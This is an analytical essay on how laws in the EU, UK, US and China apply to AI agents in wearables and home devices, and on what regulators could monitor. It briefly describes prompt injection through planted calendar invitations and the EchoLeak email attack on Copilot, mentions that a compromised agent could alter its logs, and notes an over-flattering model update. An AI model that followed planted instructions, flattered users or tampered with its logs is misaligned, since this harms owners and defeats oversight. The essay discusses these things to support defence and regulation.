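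The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied proposals to amend the Data Act, the GDPR and the AI Act. The AI Act amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. They postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. From 2 December 2026, they also ban AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

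A personal assistant that drafts and sends email belongs to neither high-risk group. Its provider must make sure people who deal with it directly know it is an AI system, unless that is obvious. Companies that supply general-purpose models have had separate documentation duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also report serious incidents.

### Britain, the United States and China

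The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure regime has three main requirements. Makers may not give all their devices the same default password, must tell the public how to report security problems, and must publish how long the product will get security updates. They can choose a very short update period. The password rule wouldn't have stopped the DJI intrusion. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

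In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it kept children's Alexa recordings and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. That penalty relied on a law specific to children's data. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair practices, and consumers can't sue under that ban.

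The Federal Communications Commission created a voluntary security label, the US Cyber Trust Mark, in March 2024. UL Solutions, the company chosen to run it, withdrew in December 2025, before any product carried the label.

State laws fill some gaps. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020, but only public prosecutors can enforce the requirement. Since January 2026, the state has also regulated companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can sustain a relationship with a user. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers unless they sustain a relationship across several interactions or tend to provoke emotional responses. A speaker that gains persistent memory through an update could lose the exemption.

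China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, as the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. This could include a talking toy or a companion speaker, but probably not a bracelet that only lists its owner's appointments. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, which is hard to apply to a device that someone wears all day.

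### One misheard sentence, two emails

Suppose Maria's bracelet can send email without her confirmation. She says at breakfast, "I'm not leaving at Christmas." The software drops "not", and the agent emails her manager that she is leaving. The manager gives Maria's next project and its bonus to a colleague.

Suppose instead that she says her father should take 15 milligrams of a medicine. The software mistakes 15 for 50, the agent emails him the wrong dose, and he ends up in hospital. In both cases, nobody attacked the device, and the maker wrote the app and server software but uses another company's AI model and a third company's email service.

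The table gives the likely results if the bracelet reached the EU market after 8 December 2026. The last two rows cover its sale in the United Kingdom or the United States.

| Law | Email to the manager | Email to the father | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably no security flaw; reportable only on a broad reading | The same | Maker |
| EU general product safety law | No | Probably a reportable accident | Maker |
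| Product Liability Directive | No compensation for lost income alone | Compensation if a court finds a defect | Maker, possibly also the model provider |
| AI Act | No incident report from the bracelet's maker | The same | – |
| GDPR | Possibly a data breach | Possibly a data breach | Whoever controls the data |
| UK security rules | No | No | – |
| US FTC Act | Only if the maker misled buyers or acted unfairly | The same | Maker |

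### Security flaw or reportable incident?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". A tendency to mishear doesn't obviously fit, and TechTarget explains that routine bugs don't count as actively exploited vulnerabilities. Maria would still have lost the project if someone had caused the same email with a planted calendar invitation, but the maker would then probably have had to send a warning within 24 hours of finding out.

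The duty to report severe incidents has no such clear limit. An incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect the confidentiality or integrity of sensitive or important data or functions. The maker must say in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious act, which implies that some reportable incidents are accidents. The bracelet arguably altered Maria's words and disclosed a private remark to her manager.

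The maker would reply that its protections worked, because the agent used an account it was allowed to use and nobody got unauthorised access. For one misheard sentence, this is probably the better reading, since makers would otherwise have to report large numbers of transcription errors. That reading is less convincing if an update causes thousands of bracelets to send private remarks to the wrong people.

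The father's hospital stay could trigger a different duty under the EU's general product safety law, which requires makers to report accidents that seriously harm someone's health. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, that law applies to risks the act doesn't cover. But the maker would first have to learn that its bracelet was involved. A doctor would see only a man who had taken too much medicine, and the father would have an email that appeared to come from his daughter.

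The GDPR has its own 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches to the authorities, and emailing personal data to the wrong person can count as a breach. The household exemption might free Maria from the duty to report, but it doesn't cover the maker. Whether the maker must report depends on how much it, rather than Maria, decides what happens to the data.

### Was the bracelet defective?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes companies pay for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless. Whether it covers Maria's bracelet depends on when that individual bracelet first reaches the EU market, not when she buys it. A bracelet that a shop received in November but sold in January would still fall under the 1985 law. The directive depends on national legislation, due by 9 December 2026. In June, many member states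 had made little progress, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

The law covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover a lost bonus. The introductory recitals to this law, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), confirm that pure economic loss and privacy infringements don't by themselves trigger liability. Maria has no claim under it for the lost project, even if the bracelet was plainly defective. Her father can claim because he was injured, even though he neither bought nor used the device.

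He would have to show that the bracelet lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The maker would point out that nobody expects perfect speech recognition. He would have a better argument about the missing confirmation step, because people can reasonably expect a device to check before it sends someone a message about a dose of medicine. A line in the manual telling users to verify important messages wouldn't be enough, since under the recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker is also responsible under the recitals for harm if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

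The maker could also argue that the harm came from information, which isn't a product under the directive. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice drew a similar distinction when it held that a newspaper with an inaccurate health column wasn't a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The bracelet is different because its software changed the number and sent it, so the fault lies in how the product worked rather than in something an author wrote. No court seems to have decided such a case yet.

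Proof would be difficult if the maker, like Amazon with Bee, kept no recording showing whether Maria said 15 or 50. Under the directive, a court must presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The court must also presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence that it has, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Missing logs can count as such a breach where the law requires logging. But the Cyber Resilience Act lets users turn logging off, so an owner who does this to protect her privacy might lose evidence she needs for a claim.

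### Maker, model provider, email company or Maria?

The father's claim is easiest to bring against the device maker, which put its name on the bracelet, chose the model and decided that the agent could send messages without asking. If the company is outside the EU, he can also claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative. This would help if the maker went out of business, as Humane did. Member states may compensate victims who can't recover damages from anyone, but the directive doesn't require them to.

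The model provider can be liable too, because the directive treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. If the model turned "fifteen" into "fifty", the father could claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. The model provider has a defence if the problem lay in the bracelet's design or the bracelet maker's instructions. It might argue that it never meant its model to send medical doses unchecked.

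If the bracelet's maker had built the agent on free software such as OpenClaw, the maker would still be liable, but the volunteers who wrote the software outside any commercial activity would not.

The email company delivered the message it received, so its service wasn't defective. A related service can count as part of the bracelet if the bracelet's maker presents it that way, but the claimant would still need to find a fault in the service. That would be different if the email software had inserted the wrong dose, for instance through its own writing assistant.

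Maria's responsibility falls mainly under national law. If she had turned off a confirmation step, a court might find her careless. That wouldn't reduce her father's claim against the maker, because a third party's contribution doesn't lower the maker's liability. If Maria had taken the wrong dose herself, her carelessness could reduce her compensation. In California, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

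### A mood guessed from words or from a voice

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which comes from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics. If Maria says "I'm fine" in a flat voice and her bracelet records that she seems sad, her tone of voice can count as biometric data, but the meaning of her words does not. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices likewise exclude systems that infer emotions from written text but include those that use the rhythm of someone's typing.

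The duties therefore depend on how the bracelet reached its conclusion. If it analysed only a transcript, the emotion-recognition rules don't apply. They probably don't cover Bee's suggestion that a journalist was anxious about moving house, since Bee works from transcripts.

If the bracelet inferred Maria's emotions from her tone of voice, the system would generally be classed as high-risk from 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the act has banned employers from using bracelets to measure how angry their staff sound, except for medical or safety reasons. A note that Maria sounds tired would not count as emotion recognition, because the act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

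This distinction is hard to apply to models that process sound directly, such as the version of Gemini in VisionClaw. They take in words and tone together, so even the maker may not know which one led the model to describe someone as "sad". A maker could also argue that its product is meant to summarise conversations and that remarks about mood are a by-product. This argument might succeed because the definition depends on a system's purpose, but it would be weaker if the advertising promised emotional insights.

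Since August 2026, the AI Act has required "deployers" of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so Maria wouldn't have to tell her dinner guests that her bracelet was assessing their voices. The company might count as a deployer if it runs the system under its own authority, but that is unsettled.

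Washington State's My Health My Data Act avoids much of this difficulty. It covers information about a person's mental health even if a company inferred it from ordinary data, such as the person's words or tone of voice. It also protects people whose data a company collects in Washington, so a guest may have rights as well as the device's owner.

Whether medical-device law applies depends mainly on what the maker claims the product does. In the United States, a bracelet that suggests a walk after a stressful day can be a general wellness product, which the Food and Drug Administration mostly does not regulate. A bracelet sold to detect depression is normally a medical device and must meet the agency's requirements. EU law also takes into account the product's intended purpose. A maker can therefore sell much the same software under lighter rules by claiming less, although owners may still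 treat its guesses as a diagnosis.

### Is general law enough?

Under the Product Liability Directive, a product with an unsafe design is defective even if it doesn't malfunction, so a maker can't escape liability by showing that the device worked as designed. The directive's recitals suggest that a product may also be defective if it becomes unsafe when its internet connection fails, which could apply to Eight Sleep's overheated beds if one injured somebody. The GDPR allows compensation for distress when a company mishandles personal data. Employment law can protect people against some false messages. In Germany, for example, a false resignation email would have no effect, because the law requires a signed document.

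General rules also stay relevant longer than lists of products. The EU's security law puts home assistants and fitness bands in a stricter class, but a bracelet that sends email can fall outside that class. A special law for AI wearables could become outdated as quickly as a product list.

But this case is weakest for harms like Maria's lost project. She had no physical injury, damaged property or lost data, so she can't use the Product Liability Directive, and she may not be able to show that anyone breached the GDPR. She could sue the maker under her contract or for negligence, but the contract may limit the maker's liability, and for negligence she would have to prove carelessness. In many countries, negligence law also restricts claims for purely financial loss. Few people would go to court over a smaller error, such as an unwanted delivery or an awkward message to a friend, even if the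 same fault affected 100,000 owners.

The security laws mainly require a device to protect data and functions, so they don't fill this gap. A device can meet every such requirement, and its agent can still mistake a joke for an instruction or send a correctly heard secret to the wrong relative. None of the laws in the first table expressly requires confirmation before an agent sends a message or spends money.

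The view that general law is enough is therefore convincing for the father's injury, at least in the EU from 9 December 2026, but much less so for Maria's loss. General law also helps only if someone finds out what went wrong. Maria may never learn why her manager chose a colleague, and the maker has no clear duty to count such errors or report them.

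## What would regulators need to monitor?

The email that lost Maria her project would leave records at three companies. The bracelet's maker might still have a transcript, the model provider might have a record of the request, and the email company would have the message. But none of these records would show that she had said "not". If a regulator asked today how often bracelets send such emails, even willing companies could not answer.

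The table lists a suggested measure for each of six failures. The last column shows how the EU laws described earlier apply, since most of the reporting duties are European.

| Failure | What to measure | Who holds the data | How an outsider could check | Must anyone report it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Share of orders, messages and commands that owners cancel or correct | Maker, shop, email company | Give scripted requests to devices bought in shops | Usually not; serious injuries probably |
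| Injected instruction | Attack success rate in tests; attacks found in use | Maker, model provider | Plant harmless instructions in a test account's calendar or on a sign | Yes, within 24 hours, if the maker learns that an attacker has exploited a security flaw |
| Memory kept after deletion | Share of deleted test facts the device still discloses after 2, 30 and 90 days | Maker | Use invented owners | Not routinely |
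| Disclosure to a third party | Share of outgoing messages with a stored fact the task didn't need | Maker, email company, recipient | Have the device write to an address the tester controls | Possibly, within 72 hours, as a data breach |
| Bystander capture | Share of people who notice the device; facts stored about people other than the owner | Maker, for stored facts; nobody, for noticing | Stage a conversation, then question the guests and search the memory | No |
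| Simultaneous failure | Devices that lose a function in the same hour, and for how long | Maker, cloud company | Keep test devices running in several regions | Possibly, as a severe security incident |

Some of these measures miss much of the harm. Owners can cancel a wrong order once the parcel arrives, but Maria never corrected the email because she didn't know about it. A low correction rate may therefore mean either that a device works well or that its owners can't see what it does.

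### What 10,000 tests without a failure show

Before a device goes on sale, a tester could connect it to dummy accounts and work through scripted requests, some with a television on and some with a planted calendar invitation. Few agents seem to be tested this way by outsiders. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 widely used AI agents and found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them, though some companies may test without publishing anything.

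An agent that completes 10,000 test tool calls without a failure may still fail many times in use. If each call fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in the test is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

Now suppose a million people own the device and use it as much as people used VisionClaw, the smart-glasses agent. Liu and colleagues recorded 10.1 requests a day and 3.2 tool executions per request:

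$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 10.1 \times 3.2 \approx 32.3 \text{ million tool calls a day}$$

$$32.3 \text{ million} \times 0.0003 \approx 9{,}700$$

The device could pass the test and still make up to about 9,700 harmful calls a day, though the true number could be zero.

The usage rate comes from four researchers who were testing their own system. It also counts only the days they used it, an average of 13.8 days each during February and March. Over all 59 days, their use averaged about 2.4 requests a day, which would lower the limit to about 2,300 harmful calls. Many calls also can't do much damage by themselves. About 12% of VisionClaw's tool executions were web searches and page retrievals, though another 31% operated a browser, which can be used to fill in a form or place an order.

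To lower the limit to ten harmful calls a day at the original rate, a tester would need about 9.7 million independent calls without a failure. Repeated runs of the same script may not be independent. If a device either always or never misreads a given receipt, repeating the script adds no information, so 10,000 runs of the same 100 scripts give the tester only 100 observations. Those rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

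Tests before sale can still find frequent faults, such as VisionClaw's trouble with receipts, and check whether a planted instruction can bypass the confirmation step. Regulators would have to look for rare faults after the sale.

### Audits with invented users

The FORGETMENOT audit of five assistants' memories is a good model for checks after sale, because it needed no help from the companies and no real person's private information. Jarin and colleagues used software to type the messages in 732 sessions with each assistant. Collecting the data took about 80 hours per assistant.

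A listening bracelet would take longer to audit because auditors would have to play recorded speech to it at normal speed, though they could test several bracelets at once. Each fictional owner would need a phone, an email account and perhaps a payment card with a low limit.

Auditors could test several rows of the table with one set of invented people. The invented owner tells the agent about an illness, deletes the record and asks about it a month later. The owner then has the agent write to an address the auditors control, and they check what the message discloses. An invented dinner guest mentions a divorce, and the auditors look for it in the owner's memory page. They should also set up an account that never received these facts, to catch lucky guesses.

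Auditors would need to repeat the audit after major updates, using new facts each time in case the old ones have become known. Companies may also interfere with the audit. Jarin and colleagues had to deal with defences against automated use, and a maker that recognised a test account could treat it better than other accounts. Auditors could reduce that risk by buying devices in ordinary shops, and a legal right to test would stop makers from blocking them.

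Unlike real families, invented users interrupt each other or change their minds mid-sentence only if someone scripts it. An audit that uses them can therefore show that deletion fails, but not how often a device misunderstands people at home.

### What a tool-call log should contain

To find out why an agent did something, an investigator needs a record of the steps before it. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The experts' list includes the agent's messages, the tools it could use and did use, everything it read from or wrote to memory, and whose permission it was using. It also includes how much independence the designers intended and how much the agent had at the time, which can differ, for example if the owner of an agent that normally asks before sending email has turned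 that setting off.

In the case of the email telling Maria's father to take 50 milligrams instead of 15, a log might show that the agent sent it at 8:14 without confirmation, had read nothing from memory and had opened no outside message. That would make a planted instruction unlikely. If the transcript showed 15, the model changed the number, but if it showed 50, a speech recognition error is the more likely cause, though only the audio could rule out that Maria misspoke.

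When several programs share a task, the log has to cover all of them. In VisionClaw, one model describes the task and another agent carries it out, so the record of either step may look fine on its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging the whole chain, including what each agent hands to the next, and giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its logs, so ordinary software should write them where the agent can't change them.

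Companies do not need to report most of this material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes what a company should report from what it should only keep in case investigators ask for it. A report would include the exact version of the model and system, the tools involved and a redacted log. The company would keep the full log, a history of changes to the system, and details such as what was in a shopping cart before and after the agent used it.

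How long companies should keep logs is harder to settle. Ezell and colleagues suggest a limited initial period, which companies could extend for an investigation, and cite Anthropic's default at the time of 30 days. They would allow longer storage for agents that can make purchases or help with financial decisions, which would include many household agents. The EU's AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems, a category that excludes most personal assistants. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even six months may be too short if an attacker plants false memories gradually.

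### Incidents and near misses

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems and arises when someone suffers one of the harms the Act lists. As Pustozerova and colleagues explain, an attacker can take over an agent without causing any of these harms, and the incident then doesn't have to be reported under that duty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers some of these cases, but neither law would probably require a report of a planted instruction that the agent ignored.

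Such near misses could be valuable to monitor because they are more common than injuries and may have the same causes. In aviation, EU law combines mandatory and voluntary reports, requires identifying details to be removed, and protects the people who file them from most punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI.

The comparison with airlines is limited because airlines employ trained people who recognise a near miss and have time to write it up, whereas the owner of a smart speaker will just say "no, stop" without reporting it. An owner's "no" at a confirmation step may mean the device was about to make a mistake, so the device would have to count these answers itself. Its maker could then publish the share of confirmation requests refused for each type of action, without disclosing what anyone said.

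Some of those owners will have changed their minds. The share also falls if people start saying yes without listening, so the device appears to improve even though its safeguard is getting weaker. The share would be more useful if regulators also tracked the number of orders that owners approve and then cancel.

Incident reports can themselves cause harm by exposing confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose such information in the report that follows. They recommend that standard reports use fixed categories instead of free text, with more detail given only to those who need it. For a household device, this would also keep details about the family out of a public database.

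### Updates, permissions and the number of devices that act

A regulator comparing error rates needs to know when each update happened. A useful update notice would give the date, the old and new model versions, the share of devices affected, any new tools, and any change to the confirmation step.

The maker may not foresee what an update will do. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. A dated notice of an update like this would help outsiders connect a rise in complaints with the new version, though they could not have predicted the problem from it.

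Regulators most need to know when a device gains new permissions. A maker could notify them before a device can spend money, send messages or open doors, report a new model on the day of release, and list minor fixes once a quarter. If makers had to announce every small fix, regulators would soon stop reading the notices. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question when an agent should be reassessed after an update or a connection to new tools.

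Sales figures are a poor measure of how many devices act without asking, because one owner may use a bracelet only to take notes while another lets the same model send email. Regulators would need to know how many devices have each permission switched on. For example, the maker of a million bracelets might report that 700,000 only record, 250,000 draft messages and 50,000 send them without confirmation. If an update then turned on sending without confirmation for everyone who uses drafts, the last group would grow to 300,000 with no change in sales.

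Staufer and colleagues use a finer, five-level scale, from a user who directs every step to one who only watches. Makers presumably already have counts of the permissions set in their customers' accounts, and no one could learn anything about a particular home from the totals. Amazon doesn't appear to publish how many Alexa+ customers let the assistant buy things at a target price.

### What incident databases and agent indexes cover

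The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect cases from news articles. A third collection, AVID, depends on public or voluntarily provided information. Ezell and colleagues found that these collections lack the logs, system details and tool information needed to establish what caused an incident.

Incident databases are good at recording conspicuous failures. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the smart beds that got stuck during the Amazon outage, but a wrong email about a job would never make the news. Broad categories also hide differences in cause. Two unwanted purchases might look the same in a database even if a television caused one and an attacker caused the other, and they would need very different remedies.

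There is little public information even about a well-known flaw. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could list likely causes, but without the logs and system documentation they could not establish why the assistant followed the hidden instructions or judge whether the fix was adequate.

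*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the closest thing to a public register of agents, but it includes no wearable or household agents. Its 30 agents are 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. Its researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, and 12 of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring or only warned users who had reached a limit. The researchers relied on public documents and companies' corrections and didn't test the agents. Only four companies sent substantive comments, so a voluntary register of household devices might also have many gaps.

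### Identifying the agent behind an action

A log is of little use to someone who doesn't know which company to ask for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes identifiers for agents, partly to help with incidents. An internet address may not identify a single agent, but the access tokens agents use for services such as email could help. If Maria's email had been labeled as sent by an agent, her manager might have checked with her before reassigning the project.

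OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests to websites cryptographically, so a site can use a public key to verify that they are genuine. It was the only agent in the index to do so, and only 7 of the 30 agents published stable identifying details. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to judge whether agent identifiers would work at scale. Attackers could also use these identifiers to single out particular agents and their owners.

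Governments have started to work on this, though not with wearables in mind. Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register a code for an agent acting on their behalf, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). Registration would be voluntary, and at first each person could register only one agent. The scheme would be a poor fit for a speaker shared by four people, or for someone with agents in both a bracelet and a speaker.

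Estonia's bill to register AI agents has many critics. In ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, which helped build Estonia's digital government, said that registration alone "gives us nothing" unless the agent can securely prove its identity. Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, replied that a technical group was working in parallel and that the law would not require anyone to take part.

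Singapore is considering a national registry and has explored identifying agents through the internet's domain name system, which links web addresses to computers. Four technology companies demonstrated a method in October, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*. In the United States, the standards agency NIST published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The proposed project would examine how to trace an agent's actions to the person who authorised them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

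*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to trace agents without registering them. The victim sees what an agent does but not whose it is, while the company running the model has the account but doesn't see the harm. If an agent keeps sending someone unwanted messages, an authorised body replies with a message that contains an unusual code, such as "RMA-7T4Q19", and notes the time. It then asks model companies to search their logs for that code within a short period, to find the account whose agent read the message.

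In the team's tests, this worked almost perfectly when the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide. If an owner rewrites incoming text to remove such codes, the team uses features of the content that the agent needs for its task. The method doesn't work for models that people run on their own computers. It also requires that a company be able to search its customers' requests, and confidential computing of the kind Amazon describes for Bee is meant to prevent that. A maker would have to give up some of that protection or build a search that runs inside the protected servers.

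### A log of everything the household does

Bee's case shows the main objection to this logging. A complete record of a household agent's actions would reveal when people come home, what they buy, whom they write to and which illnesses they ask about. A regulator that required such records to protect families from their devices would create another store of private information that hackers, police and divorce lawyers would want. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability. In one of their examples, an agent watches over a home's devices, but somebody has to monitor the agent too, and others with access to the same data may use it for their own ends.

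A speaker or the owner's phone could store the agent's log, so the company never receives it. At VisionClaw's rate, six months of use would produce about 5,900 entries, which a phone can easily hold as text. To make tampering detectable, the device could send the company a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which would later show whether anyone had changed an entry but wouldn't reveal the log's contents.

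Storing the log only on a phone protects the household from the company, but a controlling partner with access to the phone could still read when the front door opened and what the other person asked the speaker. The log would also be lost if the phone were lost. Since each owner would see only their own odd delivery, nobody would notice if 10,000 other homes had received the same one.

Aggregated statistics can reveal small changes across many orders. If customers normally cancel 1% of 100,000 orders a day, an update that raises the rate to 1.2% adds 200 cancellations a day, while chance alone typically changes the daily total by about 30. The maker needs to report only the number of orders and the number of cancellations.

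Small totals can still identify people, for instance if a town has only one user of a certain medical device. Statisticians can add random noise to the figures to hide individual households. Noise of about ten barely changes a count of 1,200 but overwhelms a count of three, and a regulator may need to detect three people in hospital. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Regulators can therefore use aggregated statistics to monitor common, minor errors, but they need individual reports of serious injuries.

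**Sampling.** A regulator could have reviewers examine one tool call in 1,000. For a million devices at VisionClaw's rate, they would review about 32,000 calls a day and read a call from each household about once a month. If one call in 100,000 were harmful, a day's sample would have a 28% chance of including at least one harmful call, and a week's sample would have a 90% chance.

But a reviewer may not recognise a mistake, because "I'm leaving at Christmas" looks like an ordinary email. Maria would know, so the device could ask her instead: "I sent this to your manager yesterday. Is it what you meant?" It would report only her yes or no. If one owner in ten answered, there would still be more than 3,000 answers a day, and no stranger would have read anything. Owners who answer may differ from those who don't, and some mistakes would be discovered too late to fix. Still, this seems a better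 use of sampling than paying people to read families' messages.

The company or device could keep detailed logs locked until an incident occurs, then release only those from the relevant hour. Jenkins and colleagues suggest several tools for this, including different access rights for different investigators and shorter storage for routine data. Their proposals come from a three-day workshop with 30 experts, who did not test them.

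A court can still order the release of locked logs, and a thief can steal them. Someone must also notice an incident while its log still exists, and nobody did in Maria's case. Owners will also be able to switch off the logging that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. Those who do may include the people who most need to hide information from a violent partner, and it would be wrong to deny them that choice to improve statistics.

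No single reply answers the whole objection, but a combination would answer most of it. Makers could routinely report totals and owners' yes-or-no answers, keep short, detailed logs on the device, and open those logs only with the owner's consent or a court order. This would not solve the problem for bystanders, because a guest whose remark led to a tool call would appear in the host's log and have no say over its release.

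### Small makers, and the case for waiting

Large companies already have staff who could produce such reports, but a start-up with 12 employees might have to delay its product to do so. Regulators could tie duties to the number of devices that act. If a small maker has sold 10,000 devices, the same clean test of 10,000 calls is consistent with at most about 97 harmful calls a day, not 9,700. Less monitoring after sale could be reasonable for that maker, unless its product controls door locks or heating, where one failure may injure someone.

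A full exemption for small companies would go too far. Bondu was not a large company, and it left children's conversations with its toys accessible to strangers. Authorities could lower the cost of compliance by publishing a standard log format and a set of test scripts, and model providers could build logging into the software they supply.

Regulators also have limited capacity. In November 2026, the European Commission was still urging Estonia, one of Europe's most digitally advanced countries, to set up national oversight for the AI Act, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. If regulators don't have time to read makers' reports, the money spent producing them will be wasted.

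There is a serious case for waiting, because most wearables on sale only record or make suggestions, and rules written now might lead regulators to measure the wrong things. Pustozerova and colleagues note that few attacks on AI systems have come to light outside research, because criminals find phishing and stolen passwords cheaper. Ansper complained that the Estonian bill came before the technology it depends on, and the same could be said of detailed logging rules for bracelets.

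But Alexa+ already buys things, and an update could let a recorder do the same. Regulators who start measuring only after such an update will have no earlier figures to compare. There is little reason to delay permission counts, notices of major updates and audits with invented users, since none of them require logs from anyone's home. Mandatory logs are more intrusive and could wait until a set number of devices, say 100,000 of one model, can spend money or send messages without asking the user. Without permission counts, nobody outside the company would know when a model had reached that number.
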